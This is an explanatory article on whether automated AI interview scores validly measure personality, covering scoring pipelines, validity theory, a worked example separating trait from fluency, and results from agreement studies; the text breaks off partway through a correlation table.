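# Do AI interview scores measure personality? Construct validity in automated hiring assessment

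## How automated interview scoring works and what "measuring personality" means

Automated interview scoring uses software to turn a job applicant's interview answers into numbers. Usually there is no interviewer. The applicant opens a link, reads a fixed question, and either types an answer or talks to a webcam for a minute or two. The software then produces an automated interview score, named after a personality trait, such as conscientiousness, or a work behaviour, such as teamwork. Recruiters use the scores to help decide who goes through to the next round.

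Nobody can observe conscientiousness directly, so testers have to infer it from behaviour. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the inference, such as the inference that an applicant who scored 80 is conscientious. The inference can fail without anyone noticing, because a recruiter can't tell from the score alone whether it mostly tracks how organised and dependable applicants are or how long they talk.

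Figures on how many employers do this are imprecise because most surveys ask about AI in recruitment as a whole. The best evidence of current practice comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* (2026) describes employers who score competencies from written answers and from transcripts of in-person or video interviews, and employers who predict applicants' personality types from the language, tone and content of their speech. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

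SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. (The report gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) Most uses were routine, such as parsing résumés and scheduling interviews, so the share using AI to score interviews is at most 27% and probably well below that. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

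*How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), reports that in Britain, in-person interviews are still run almost entirely by humans and AI-only assessment is limited, though 62% of employers expect to use AI in recruitment. Reported rates vary widely between surveys. An earlier ISE survey found 28% of 169 employers using AI in recruitment, with video interview analysis among the common uses, according to The Independent's *Rise in employers using AI to help recruit university graduates* (2023). Ulster University reported 4% in September 2025. AI interview scoring looks like a minority practice. It is probably concentrated among large employers with many applicants, and if so, it reaches a larger share of applicants than of employers.

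### From a recorded answer to a number

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built a scoring system from existing tools, and *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021) describes each step, which makes it a useful example. To draw out conscientiousness, they asked people to describe a long-term project they had managed and how they kept it on schedule. Suppose an applicant talks for ninety seconds about organising a charity run.

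Software first transcribes the speech, then computes verbal cues, which describe what the applicant says. These cues are the number of words, the proportion of words longer than six letters, counts for 70 predefined word categories, and counts of every word or two-word phrase that appeared in at least 2% of interviews. If the applicant says "volunteer" five times, the cue for that word is 5. A second program extracts vocal cues, which describe how the answer sounds. These include pitch, loudness, speech rate and the length of unvoiced stretches, measured in overlapping 30-second windows that start one second apart.

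A third program uses the video to measure the angle of the head, the strength of 19 facial muscle movements, and which of those movements tend to occur together. The pairings help distinguish a smile that involves the eyes from one that involves only the mouth. Hickman and colleagues used these raw movements instead of software that outputs emotions such as "happy", because facial expressions depend heavily on context. For example, someone under stress in an interview may be working hard to look calm.

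The charity run is now a row of several hundred numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a cue and each b is a weight. The weights come from training. The researchers start with interviews for which they already have a conscientiousness number, y, for each person, and the computer searches for the weights that minimise

Σ(y − score)² + λ[α Σ|b| + (1 − α) Σb²/2]

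The first term is the prediction error, summed over people. The second is a penalty on large weights. The researchers included it because they had so many cues and only 317 to 432 people in each full training sample. An unpenalised fit would pick up chance patterns, such as the three most conscientious people all happening to mention dogs. The setting λ controls how heavy the penalty is, and α controls how readily the fit drops a cue altogether. This is called elastic net regression. To check the result, the researchers split the sample into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part.

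An automated interview scoring system is a statistical model trained to reproduce human ratings or self-reports from interview cues. Its weights are fixed after training, so the same recording always gets the same score.

Commercial versions differ in their components. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) describes how HireVue, a large American vendor, worked at the time. Its typical assessment asked one question per trait or competency and drew its cues from the transcript. It counted words and also used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that converts a passage into numbers reflecting meaning and context. A conventional prediction model then weighted these cues, so a product can contain a language model and still be a trained scoring model.

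Scoring with a language model omits the fitting step. The employer or vendor gives a general-purpose large language model the transcript of the charity-run answer, a definition of conscientiousness and a rubric describing low, middling and high answers. The model returns a number, often with a paragraph of reasons. Human raters have long worked from similar documents. In *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), trained raters used scales with behavioural descriptions attached to the points to assess 646 people who had recorded interviews for a fictitious management traineeship.

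A scorer that reads only the transcript has no access to the candidate's voice or face, apart from traces such as filler words, broken sentences and transcription errors. There is also no list of weights to inspect, and the reasons the model gives are further output that may not describe how it produced the score. Most importantly, nobody has fitted the scorer to a measured trait. Its connection to conscientiousness rests on the wording of the rubric and on whatever associations between ways of talking and kinds of people the model learned from its training text. This makes it quick to set up, since a new rubric takes an afternoon and a trained scoring model takes hundreds of rated interviews. An employer can therefore start using one before anyone has collected a single comparison measure.

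### Traits and competencies

Most research on personality scoring uses the Big Five, the standard trait model in psychology. It describes people by their extraversion (sociable and assertive), agreeableness (warm and cooperative), conscientiousness (organised and persistent), emotional stability (calm under stress) and openness (curious and imaginative). Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, prefer HEXACO, a related model with a sixth trait, honesty-humility. Psychologists normally measure these traits by questionnaire. For example, participants in two of Hickman and colleagues' student samples rated themselves on 50 items using a five-point scale.

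A trait, such as agreeableness, is a tendency that shows up across many situations. A competency, such as working well in a team, is narrower. Zhang and colleagues define job-related competencies as observable, work-relevant capabilities that reflect how well someone can meet the demands of a particular position. Employers now buy a lot of competency scoring. The ICO's list of practices mentions competencies or skills in several places and personality types once.

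Scoring competencies instead of traits is safer in one respect. A teamwork score is a claim about behaviour at work, which colleagues can observe, while an agreeableness score is a claim about the whole person. But a candidate's answer about teamwork is only an account of it, and someone who gives a good account may not work well with others. The boundary between competencies and traits is also unclear in practice. HireVue's 2021 library grouped the Big Five with dependability, composure and compassion, which are close to everyday words for conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness. Zhang and colleagues count recruiter-rated interview performance and even cognitive ability as competencies. Renaming a score changes the kind of evidence needed to support it but doesn't remove the need for evidence.

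### The label decides what the model predicts

Training teaches a model to predict a number for each person, called the label, so the choice of label determines what the finished score predicts. The label can be a self-report, meaning the person's own answers to a questionnaire, an observer rating from someone who watched or read the interview, or a record of an event, such as whether the person was hired.

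Hickman and colleagues trained separate models on self-reports and observer ratings for five traits in three samples, thirty models in all. They used the same types of cue and the same fitting method for every model. How much the choice of label matters depends on how closely self-reports and observer ratings agree, which is usually measured with the correlation coefficient, r. It is the average product of each person's two scores, with each score expressed as its distance from that measure's average in standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. For example, r is positive if applicants whom observers rate as more extraverted also tend to rate themselves as more extraverted.

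The correlation between self-report and observer rating, averaged across the three samples, was .33 for extraversion, .30 for agreeableness, .20 for emotional stability, .15 for openness and .09 for conscientiousness. At .09, self-reported and observer-rated conscientiousness are nearly two different variables. If both measures follow a bell curve, observers would put about 53% of the people who rate themselves in the top half for conscientiousness in the top half too, compared with 50% by chance.

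Neither self-reports nor observer ratings measure a trait directly. People know their own thoughts and feelings, but they also like to think well of themselves, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate. Observers see only outward behaviour, and little of it. In Hickman and colleagues' second sample, at least four undergraduate research assistants, with an hour or two of training, watched each person for about seven minutes and filled in a ten-item questionnaire. A model trained on their ratings predicts what a few students would think of a stranger after seven minutes. The training can't show whether those impressions are a good guide to character.

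Observer ratings have a practical advantage as labels because the observers and the software work from the same recording. Hickman and colleagues expected models trained on observer ratings to do better for this reason. But if raters mistake fast talkers for organised people, a model matches their ratings more closely by making the same mistake.

Labels taken from hiring records are even further removed from personality. The HireVue paper lists an assessment for flight attendants whose target was "hiring outcomes". Such a score estimates how likely the airline's selection process was to pick someone, so it also reflects any part of that process unrelated to the job.

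### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores. If applicants answer the same interview questions twice, say two weeks apart, the correlation between their first and second scores is the test–retest reliability. Hickman and colleagues used this design with 99 students. For comparison, they cite reliabilities of .63 to .83 over six years for personality questionnaires and only .26 to .35 over one year for employment interviews. Interview scores can change because people practise, have bad days, or tell a different story the second time.

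Low reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with other measures. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a score has a reliability of .50 and the questionnaire it should match has .80, the ceiling is √.40, or about .63, even if both measure exactly the same construct. But high reliability does not show that a score measures the intended construct. A program that only counted words would give perfectly repeatable scores for any given transcript.

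Convergent evidence is a high correlation with other measures of the same construct. For example, the software's conscientiousness scores should rise with trained observers' conscientiousness ratings. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation with measures of different constructs, so the same scores should correlate much less with ratings of extraversion. Both are needed because, if all five trait scores just rose with talkativeness, each might still correlate fairly well with observers' ratings of the same trait, since talkative people also impress observers. Only the correlations between scores and ratings of different traits would expose the problem. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had examined discriminant evidence for automated video interviews.

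Human ratings have this weakness too, which matters because they serve as labels. In Hickman and colleagues' third sample, observers' conscientiousness ratings correlated .45 with their own ratings of emotional stability and .15 with the interviewees' self-reported conscientiousness. Some of that .45 may be real, since the two traits also correlate in self-reports (.24 in the same sample). The rest looks like a general good or bad impression that affects ratings across traits, and a model that reproduces the ratings accurately will reproduce that effect.

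Criterion validity is the correlation of a score with an outcome that matters, such as a supervisor's rating a year after hiring. A score can have criterion validity without construct validity. A "conscientiousness" score that really measured verbal fluency might predict sales well, which might satisfy an employer who only wanted sales, but an applicant told that they lack conscientiousness would have learned something false. Evidence on outcomes is harder to collect than evidence of agreement with raters. Hickman and colleagues had grades and admission-test scores, but SIOP, the American society for work psychologists, notes in its summary of their study that it did not cover job performance. Employers often do not check outcomes either. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said that they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

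### Five sources of validity evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, is the reference document on validity. Its 2014 edition treats validity as a property of an interpretation for a particular use. On this view, the claim "our interview software is validated" is incomplete unless it specifies how the scores are interpreted and used. Reading a score as a description of an applicant's personality and using it to forecast job performance each require their own evidence.

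The *Standards* sorts the evidence by where it comes from. The right-hand column applies the scheme to interview scoring.

| Source of evidence | What it asks of an interview score | Studies that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions and cues cover the construct? | Expert review of questions; inspection of the cues a model uses |
| Response processes | Do applicants answer, and does the scorer judge, in the way the interpretation assumes? | Experiments on applicants who know that AI will score them; tests that alter one signal and rescore the answer |
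| Internal structure | Do the parts of the assessment relate to each other as the trait model predicts? | Correlations among one assessment's trait scores, or among scores from its separate questions |
| Relations to other variables | Does the score go with what it should, and only with that? | Agreement studies; group comparisons; studies of job outcomes |
| Consequences of use | Do the promised benefits appear, and does any harm trace back to faulty measurement? | Comparisons of hiring rates between groups; follow-up of what happens after an employer adopts the scores |

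Zhang and colleagues' choice of questions is a small example of content evidence. They began with 86 common interview questions and screened out 25. Seventeen professional recruiters then rated how often they used the remaining questions, four personality experts also judged them, and the researchers kept the two rated highest. For the questions aimed at single traits, the experts chose four from a pool of 25, including one about how the applicant reacts when someone is annoying (for agreeableness) and one about disorganised workspaces (for conscientiousness). This supports the claim that the answers contain relevant material, but it doesn't show whether a scorer uses that material or something else in the recording.

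Under the *Standards*, a gap in pass rates between groups does not by itself make scores invalid. Suppose applicants with a regional accent pass an automated interview less often. The groups might differ in the attribute that the employer meant to measure. The gap counts against validity if it comes from construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that arise from anything other than the construct. This would happen if the software mistranscribed the accented speech and the garbled text then received a lower score. The gap also counts against validity if the assessment leaves out an important part of the construct on which those applicants would have done well.

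## When a speech or appearance cue is evidence of a trait, and when it is a proxy

Software can measure quite precisely how fast an applicant speaks, but it is harder to establish what the speed means, because people speak fast for many reasons. A cue is a proxy when it affects the score but does not express the construct. Before calling a cue a proxy, one therefore has to specify the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to do that.

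For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from statements of the form "people with this attribute will, in situation X, probably act in manner Y". Conscientious people, for example, might be expected to start long projects early, keep appointments and check their work. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole system of these statements, including those that connect one construct to another, a nomological network. Testers need one whenever no single outcome is an adequate measure of the construct, as is normally the case with personality.

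They illustrate the reasoning with an invented test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. The tester therefore looks for results that would differ between the two explanations. Correlations of .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale favour anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims make ambition unlikely. A speech cue can likewise have two explanations, that the applicant is extraverted or that the applicant is a practised speaker.

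Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that two threats to construct validity operate in every assessment. One is construct-irrelevant variance, and the other is construct under-representation, where the assessment misses part of the construct. An interview with one question about keeping a project on schedule covers the planning side of conscientiousness but misses, for example, whether the applicant is careful with other people's money.

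Irrelevant variance can make a score too low or too high. When the questions on a subject test are hard to read, poor readers score too low for what they know, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. An applicant who happens to have rehearsed the exact interview question gains the same kind of advantage.

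Reducing one threat can increase the other. A scorer that uses only the transcript misses the energy in an applicant's voice, which is plausibly part of extraversion. Adding vocal cues would capture that energy, but also the effects of the applicant's accent, headset and room acoustics.

### The lens model

The lens model is a diagram of how people use cues they can observe to judge something they cannot. It places the hidden quantity, called the criterion, on the left, the judgement on the right, and the cues between them like a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to the psychologist Fritz Heider. His colleague Egon Brunswik developed it to study visual perception and made experiments and numbers central to it.

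A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the criterion, and cue utilisation is how strongly it relates to the judgement. Accuracy is the correlation between criterion and judgement. In a 1955 study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was .47. Because every patient had an IQ score, the researchers could measure ecological validity as well as cue utilisation. Personality has no equally accepted measure, so interview researchers can see how a cue relates to the ratings much more easily than how it relates to the trait.

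In these terms, a proxy is a cue with high utilisation and low ecological validity. In research that Hickman and colleagues cite, interviewers' judgements of extraversion, emotional stability and openness shift with speech rate and with variation in pitch and loudness. There is also evidence of ecological validity for emotional stability, since interviewees who describe themselves as stable speak faster and pause less. Eye contact and open posture look less satisfactory, because they influence interviewers' judgements of all five traits but the cited evidence of ecological validity covers only agreeableness.

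No cue is a perfect guide, because one effect can have several causes. Brunswik's original diagram includes "stray causes", unknown influences on the cues that are unrelated to the criterion. Human judgement adds noise on the right-hand side of the diagram, because people often judge identical cues differently. A trained scoring model replaces the human judge with a formula, which removes this inconsistency but not the influence of stray causes on the cues.

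### Four conditions for an accurate judgement

The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model breaks the path from trait to judgement into four steps, which he explains in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly. The judgement fails if any step fails.

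Suppose software is scoring agreeableness from an answer about an annoying colleague. The answer is relevant only if agreeable applicants handle the question differently from others. If the difference lies in a warm tone of voice, it is not available to a scorer that reads only transcripts. If the speech recogniser garbles the key sentence, the software doesn't detect the cue. The scorer also has to give the cue a sensible weight, and Funder observes that attempts to improve human judgement have mostly concentrated on this last step. A better algorithm can help detect and weight cues, but can't recover behaviour that the question didn't draw out.

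Relevance may be a particular problem for automated interviews. Psychologists distinguish strong situations, where social norms make everyone behave alike, from weak ones, where people can differ. Funder's chapter cites evidence that unstructured interviews are better for judging personality than highly structured ones, probably because they leave people more room to differ. Automated interviews, with fixed questions and a countdown clock, are among the most structured kinds.

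Strangers are usually poor judges of neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, but Hirschmüller and colleagues (2015) found in *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* that they judge it more accurately after watching people in a socially stressful situation. The researchers suspected that strangers usually see people in situations where neuroticism doesn't show. They filmed 50 people in one stressful situation, a short speech on camera, and in three less relevant ones. Groups of strangers judged the recordings, and the researchers compared these judgements with a combination of self-reports and reports from people who knew the participants. A recorded job interview is fairly similar to the speech, so it may be a reasonable place to look for emotional stability, although an applicant's nerves will also depend on how badly they need the job.

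Raters can agree with one another without being accurate. In a 1998 experiment by Blackman and Funder, judges watched 5 to 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and described one of the people in it. Average agreement among the judges barely changed, from .24 after 5 minutes to .26 after 30, while agreement with the person's self-description rose from .21 to .27. Funder argues that early impressions rest on superficial stereotypes the judges share, so they can agree even when they are largely wrong. The change is small, and self-description is an imperfect standard. But the raters who supply labels for scoring models often see only a few minutes of each applicant, when shared stereotypes should matter most.

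### Why the difference is one of degree

Fast, loud speech may express extraversion. It may equally reflect a native accent, practice or a good microphone. Whether each of these counts as irrelevant depends on the label on the score, as in this illustration:

| Reason for the fast, loud speech | Extraversion score | Communication score | Conscientiousness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant enjoys talking to people | Relevant | Partly relevant | Irrelevant |
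| The applicant is speaking a first language | Irrelevant | Relevant if the job needs fluency in that language | Irrelevant |
| The applicant has rehearsed | Mostly irrelevant | Relevant to presentations, less so to conversation | Perhaps slightly relevant, if diligent people prepare more |
| The applicant has a good microphone | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Most applicants fit several rows at once, and the recording doesn't show how much each row applies. Across a pool of applicants, differences in speech rate therefore come partly from the trait and partly from unrelated causes. How far speech rate is evidence of personality rather than a proxy depends on how much of its variance comes from the trait, which can differ between applicant pools and scores.

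In Messick's example from school testing, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American curriculum standards include it in a broader construct called mathematical power. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) makes the same point about job interviews, where clear communication can be a legitimate requirement in its own right. An employer hiring for a telephone help desk has good reason to score how clearly applicants explain things, but would need a separate justification for counting that clarity toward a conscientiousness score.

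Labeling a score "communication" doesn't justify every cue it uses, though. Speed and loudness are only rough indicators of whether a listener understands. If customers easily understand an applicant but the software lowers the applicant's score for an accent, the score is wrong as a measure of communication too.

### A worked example with a trait and fluency

Let T be an applicant's standing on a trait, say conscientiousness, and let F be fluency. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Human raters watch the interviews, and their ratings follow

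R = 0.3T + 0.6F + e

where e is everything else, such as the raters' moods and guesses, and is unrelated to T and F. The ratings have a variance of 1. Because T and F are uncorrelated, their contributions to that variance simply add up to 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. The remaining 0.55 comes from e.

Now suppose that a model recovers the predictable part of the ratings exactly:

S = 0.3T + 0.6F

The correlation between S and R is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 0.45/√0.45 = 0.67, which is high for personality research. But fluency accounts for 0.36/0.45, or 80%, of the variance in S, and the trait accounts for the other 20%.

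If the raters' weights were reversed, with 0.6 on the trait and 0.3 on fluency, the model would again correlate 0.67 with the ratings, but 80% of its variance would come from the trait. Any two weights whose squares add up to 0.45 give the same correlation, so agreement with raters alone doesn't show what the model measures.

A developer who chooses the model that agrees best with the ratings may choose the wrong one. With the original weights, a scorer that measured conscientiousness perfectly and ignored fluency would correlate only 0.30 with the ratings, so the developer would reject it in favour of one that measured fluency and ignored conscientiousness, which would correlate 0.60.

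S correlates 0.45 with the trait, while an individual rating correlates only 0.30, because the model drops the random part of the ratings. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that the software tracks conscientiousness better than the people who trained it, but the software also tracks fluency better, at 0.89 against 0.60. Averaging ratings from more raters has a similar effect, because it reduces the errors that differ between raters but not their shared liking for fluent speakers.

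Assuming that T and F are uncorrelated is unrealistic for a trait like extraversion. If they correlate 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the variance of S is 0.45 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.63, and its correlation with the trait rises to 0.76. Fluency is then fairly good evidence of the trait across the applicant pool. About 29% of the variance in S (0.18 out of 0.63) comes from the overlap between T and F, and there is no unique way to divide it between trait and fluency.

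Individuals can still lose out. If two applicants are equally extraverted but one is a standard deviation less fluent because the interview is in their second language, the less fluent one scores 0.6 lower, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

### Tests that could separate trait from fluency

The most direct check is to measure fluency separately, perhaps with a timed speaking task unrelated to the interview. If the raters' weights were 0.3 on the trait and 0.6 on fluency, S would correlate 0.89 with a perfect measure of fluency. If the weights were reversed, it would correlate 0.45. Cronbach and Meehl use this method to put limits on validity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test, then at least .40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates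 .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least .60², or 36%, is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36% and 84%. Most published validity evidence on interview scores would look more modest if researchers presented it as a range like this.

A second check compares the score with evidence about the trait from outside the interview, such as ratings by colleagues of several years or a record of missed deadlines. It works only if fluency does not also bias that evidence. If colleagues also mistake good talkers for organised people, the correlation will overstate how well the score measures the trait.

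Comparing scores for different traits is also informative. Suppose that conscientiousness and emotional stability are unrelated, and that the model scores each as 0.3 times the trait plus 0.6 times fluency. The two scores will correlate 0.80. The conscientiousness score will correlate 0.67 with raters' judgements of conscientiousness and 0.54 with their judgements of emotional stability. The convergent correlation of 0.67 would not, on its own, show that the score mostly reflects fluency.

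Experiments can go further by changing fluency without changing the trait. The same people could record the same words at two speeds, or take a short public speaking course between two interviews. Cronbach and Meehl pass on the rule that coaching counts against a test if it raises only the test scores, whereas if it also improves schoolwork, the test responded to something real. An afternoon of speaking practice is unlikely to make anyone better organised, but in the worked example, if practice raised fluency by one standard deviation, the conscientiousness score would rise by 0.89 of a standard deviation.

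For written answers or transcripts, the equivalent is to vary wording and content separately. Alsayed built 540 artificial interview answers from 60 scenarios. Each scenario had answers with positive, negative or insufficient evidence of a competency, each written in standard, conversational and concise wording. A sound scorer's result should depend on the evidence and stay the same across the three wordings. Deciding whether wordings are equivalent takes judgement, so AI annotators marked each set as equivalent, not equivalent or uncertain. Because an AI model also wrote the answers, the study is more useful as a design than as evidence about real applicants.

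The design also distinguishes missing evidence of a trait from evidence that the applicant lacks it, which a single low score does not. An applicant who gives a short answer may show neither teamwork nor a lack of it. In Messick's terms, the answer under-represents the construct, and a scorer that treats silence as a bad answer rates the applicant poorly without evidence.

Measured cue weights and correlations with job performance help distinguish evidence of a trait from a proxy, but neither is enough alone, since fluent people may also do some jobs better.

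### Traits, identity and reputation

The worked example assumes trait realism, the position that T exists independently of anyone's opinion of the applicant. Hickman and colleagues adopt this position for automated interviews. They hold that people have a true standing on each Big Five trait, which influences both how they behave and how they see themselves. On this view, all observers can be wrong, and the part of the score that comes from fluency is an error even if every rater makes it.

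Funder argues that some judgements of conscientiousness are better than others, even if all of them are opinions and the standards for checking them are imperfect. If a student, their parents and their friends all call the student conscientious, and the student then arrives on time for nearly every class over three semesters, the judgement is probably right. Five raters watching one video provide much weaker support because their evidence is less varied.

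Realism does not necessarily count against interview software. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a measure can become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings matched how hot things felt. They now trust thermometers over touch, partly because the readings fit other regularities, such as melting points. An interview score could in principle become more trusted than human ratings in the same way. It would have to fit other facts about conscientious people better than the ratings do, and closer agreement with the ratings wouldn't show this.

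In *Socioanalytic Theory*, Hogan and Blickle (2013) reject the realist picture, writing that test scores "mean what they predict, not what they refer to". They distinguish identity, how a person sees themselves, from reputation, how others see that person. They consider reputation the best available basis for predicting future behaviour because it summarises past behaviour. They also argue that the Big Five describes the structure of reputation, because it came from statistical analysis of observers' ratings.

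If the construct is observers' impressions, fluency is mostly no longer a problem. In the worked example, the shared part of the impression is 0.3T + 0.6F, which S measures perfectly. There is some evidence that reputation is worth measuring. The University of Toronto's *Reputation is key to predicting performance* describes a study in which 455 South Korean military cadets rated their own personalities and three fellow cadets rated each of them. Reputation predicted the cadets' success more accurately than identity or underlying traits did. Hogan Assessments' *What is Personality?* calls reputation the only observable, and therefore measurable, part of personality, though the company sells personality tests and so has a commercial interest in the question.

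This defence is weaker for interview scores than it first appears. Hogan and Blickle quote a definition of reputation as a collective perception that forms over time, from direct observation and from what others report. A research assistant who watches one recording lacks the knowledge that fellow cadets can have of each other, so evidence that reputation predicts performance does not automatically apply to a stranger's first impression. Hogan and Blickle also distinguish personality, which is fairly stable, from social skill, which people can learn. A polished answer after a week of practice looks more like social skill. A vendor who argues that scores mean what they predict should give employers evidence about behaviour outside the interview, not just evidence that the scores agree with the ratings of people who watched the same interview.

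Wihler, Blickle and colleagues take a middle position in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*. Their model separates trait, reputation and identity because self-ratings and others' ratings may carry different information. This seems more plausible than treating either one as the whole of personality, but it makes a score labelled only "conscientiousness" ambiguous. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this problem with an example about aggressiveness. If one person takes the word to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't.

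### Assumptions in the software

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) ask developers of algorithms to state which meaning they intend. They argue that any system that scores something unobservable contains a measurement model, even if nobody wrote it down. The model connects the construct to data through assumptions, which developers should state and test before anyone uses the scores. Because Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, this demand is more reasonable than it may sound, though many human interviewers would also struggle to meet it.

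Their clearest example comes from American healthcare. Programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions used software to find those with the greatest needs. Many of the models instead predicted future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs, but costs also reflect access to care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, and in one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. The software could have had this fault even if it predicted costs very accurately.

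For an interview score trained on observer ratings, the corresponding assumption is that a rating equals the trait plus random error. This assumption fails in the worked example because the 0.6F term is neither trait nor random error. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a new measure against a poorly validated one can give "a false sense of security". The usual test in machine learning, predicting the ratings of people whom the developers left out of training, has the same limitation. If the raters favour fluent speakers in both sets of ratings, a model that reproduces this bias will pass the test.

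## Agreement studies: scoring models trained on human ratings

Agreement studies correlate automated interview scores with another measure of the same people, usually observer ratings or self-reports. They make up most of the published research. A single correlation with raters can't show whether a score tracks the trait or fluency, so the useful studies add other comparisons, such as ratings of other traits or a second interview. Hickman and colleagues made these comparisons more thoroughly than most, and their results are a good baseline for later studies.

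### Thirty models and four groups of interviewees

The first sample was 324 online workers, who either told a personal story or talked about a dream job and a setback. The second was 432 students, who introduced themselves and described a time they had led others and a time they had worked well in a team. The third was 317 students, who answered five questions, each aimed at one Big Five trait. None of these 1,073 people was applying for a job, though many students prepared carefully or re-recorded their answers. A fourth group of 99 students did the same interview twice, about 16 days apart on average.

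The researchers tested the models with nested cross-validation, which adds a second split to the ten-part procedure for checking predictions. They set aside a tenth of the sample, split the other nine tenths ten ways to choose the elastic net settings, λ and α, and then made predictions for the people they had set aside. They tried ten values of each setting, or 100 combinations, so luck would have inflated the result if they had reported whichever combination best predicted the held-out people.

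They also fitted each model to its whole sample and tested it on the other samples, whose members had answered different questions. This second test is closer to commercial practice, because some vendors train a model on one set of questions and then let employers write their own.

The table gives the average correlation between each kind of model and the kind of rating it learned from.

| Trait | Observer-trained, same sample | Observer-trained, new samples | Self-report-trained, same sample | Self-report-trained, new samples |
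|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .65 | .64 | .13 | .07 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .26 | .11 | .09 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .44 | .01 | .04 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .21 | .21 | .10 |
| Openness | .35 | .29 | .06 | .07 |
| Average | .41 | .37 | .10 | .07 |

These models predict observers' ratings much better than they predict people's self-ratings. The models trained on observers' ratings also lost little accuracy, on average, when the interview questions changed. Agreeableness was an exception, with the model from the second sample falling from .44 to .28 on new interviews.

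Some self-report models appeared to work within samples, with values such as .30 for extraversion in the second sample and .31 for emotional stability in the third, but none averaged more than .14 for any trait in new samples.

Hickman and colleagues compared the .41 with the agreement between single raters, which averaged .46 in the first sample and .27 in the third. By that benchmark, the extraversion models did as well as or better than a single human rater in every sample, and the conscientiousness models were about level. The benchmark is somewhat lenient because the models were compared with the average of several raters, which is steadier than any one rater's scores. If single raters agree at .46, another rater would correlate about .58 with the average of three others. In the first sample, only extraversion reached that level.

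### Why self-reports are harder to recover

The software's scores agreed less with self-reports than with observer ratings partly because people filling in a questionnaire could draw on their whole lives, while observers and software had only the same recording. Self-reports and observer ratings also correlated weakly for some traits, at only .09 for conscientiousness. The low agreement with self-reports doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since self-reports have their own biases.

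Sample size may matter too. The self-report models were trained on between 170 and 382 people. Hickman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Park and colleagues, who trained models on the Facebook posts and self-reports of nearly 70,000 people and reached an average correlation of .38. So language does carry information about how people see themselves, but a few minutes of speech from a few hundred people may be too little to learn it from.

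A later study, *Beyond traditional interviews* (Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. In it, 710 people answered eight questions designed to draw out extraversion and conscientiousness. The models explained 32% of the variance in observer ratings of the two traits and 12% of the variance in self-reports, which correspond to correlations of very roughly .57 and .35. As before, the models predicted observer ratings better than self-reports, but the self-report correlation of .35 is well above the earlier .10. The models also explained more variance when the question was relevant to the trait, as the Realistic Accuracy Model would predict.

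The models did best, at 44%, on ratings of overall interview performance, where fluent speakers are most likely to score well regardless of their traits.

### Reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Researchers use a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959, to test whether a conscientiousness score measures conscientiousness in particular. The matrix lists the correlations among several traits, each measured in at least two ways, in this case by the software and by observers. The partial matrix below comes from Hickman and colleagues' second-sample models, which scored the 317 students in the third sample.

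| Observers' rating | Extraversion score | Agreeableness score | Conscientiousness score | Emotional stability score | Openness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .66 | .19 | .54 | .37 | .45 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .28 | .30 | .16 | .13 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .03 | .54 | .32 | .36 |
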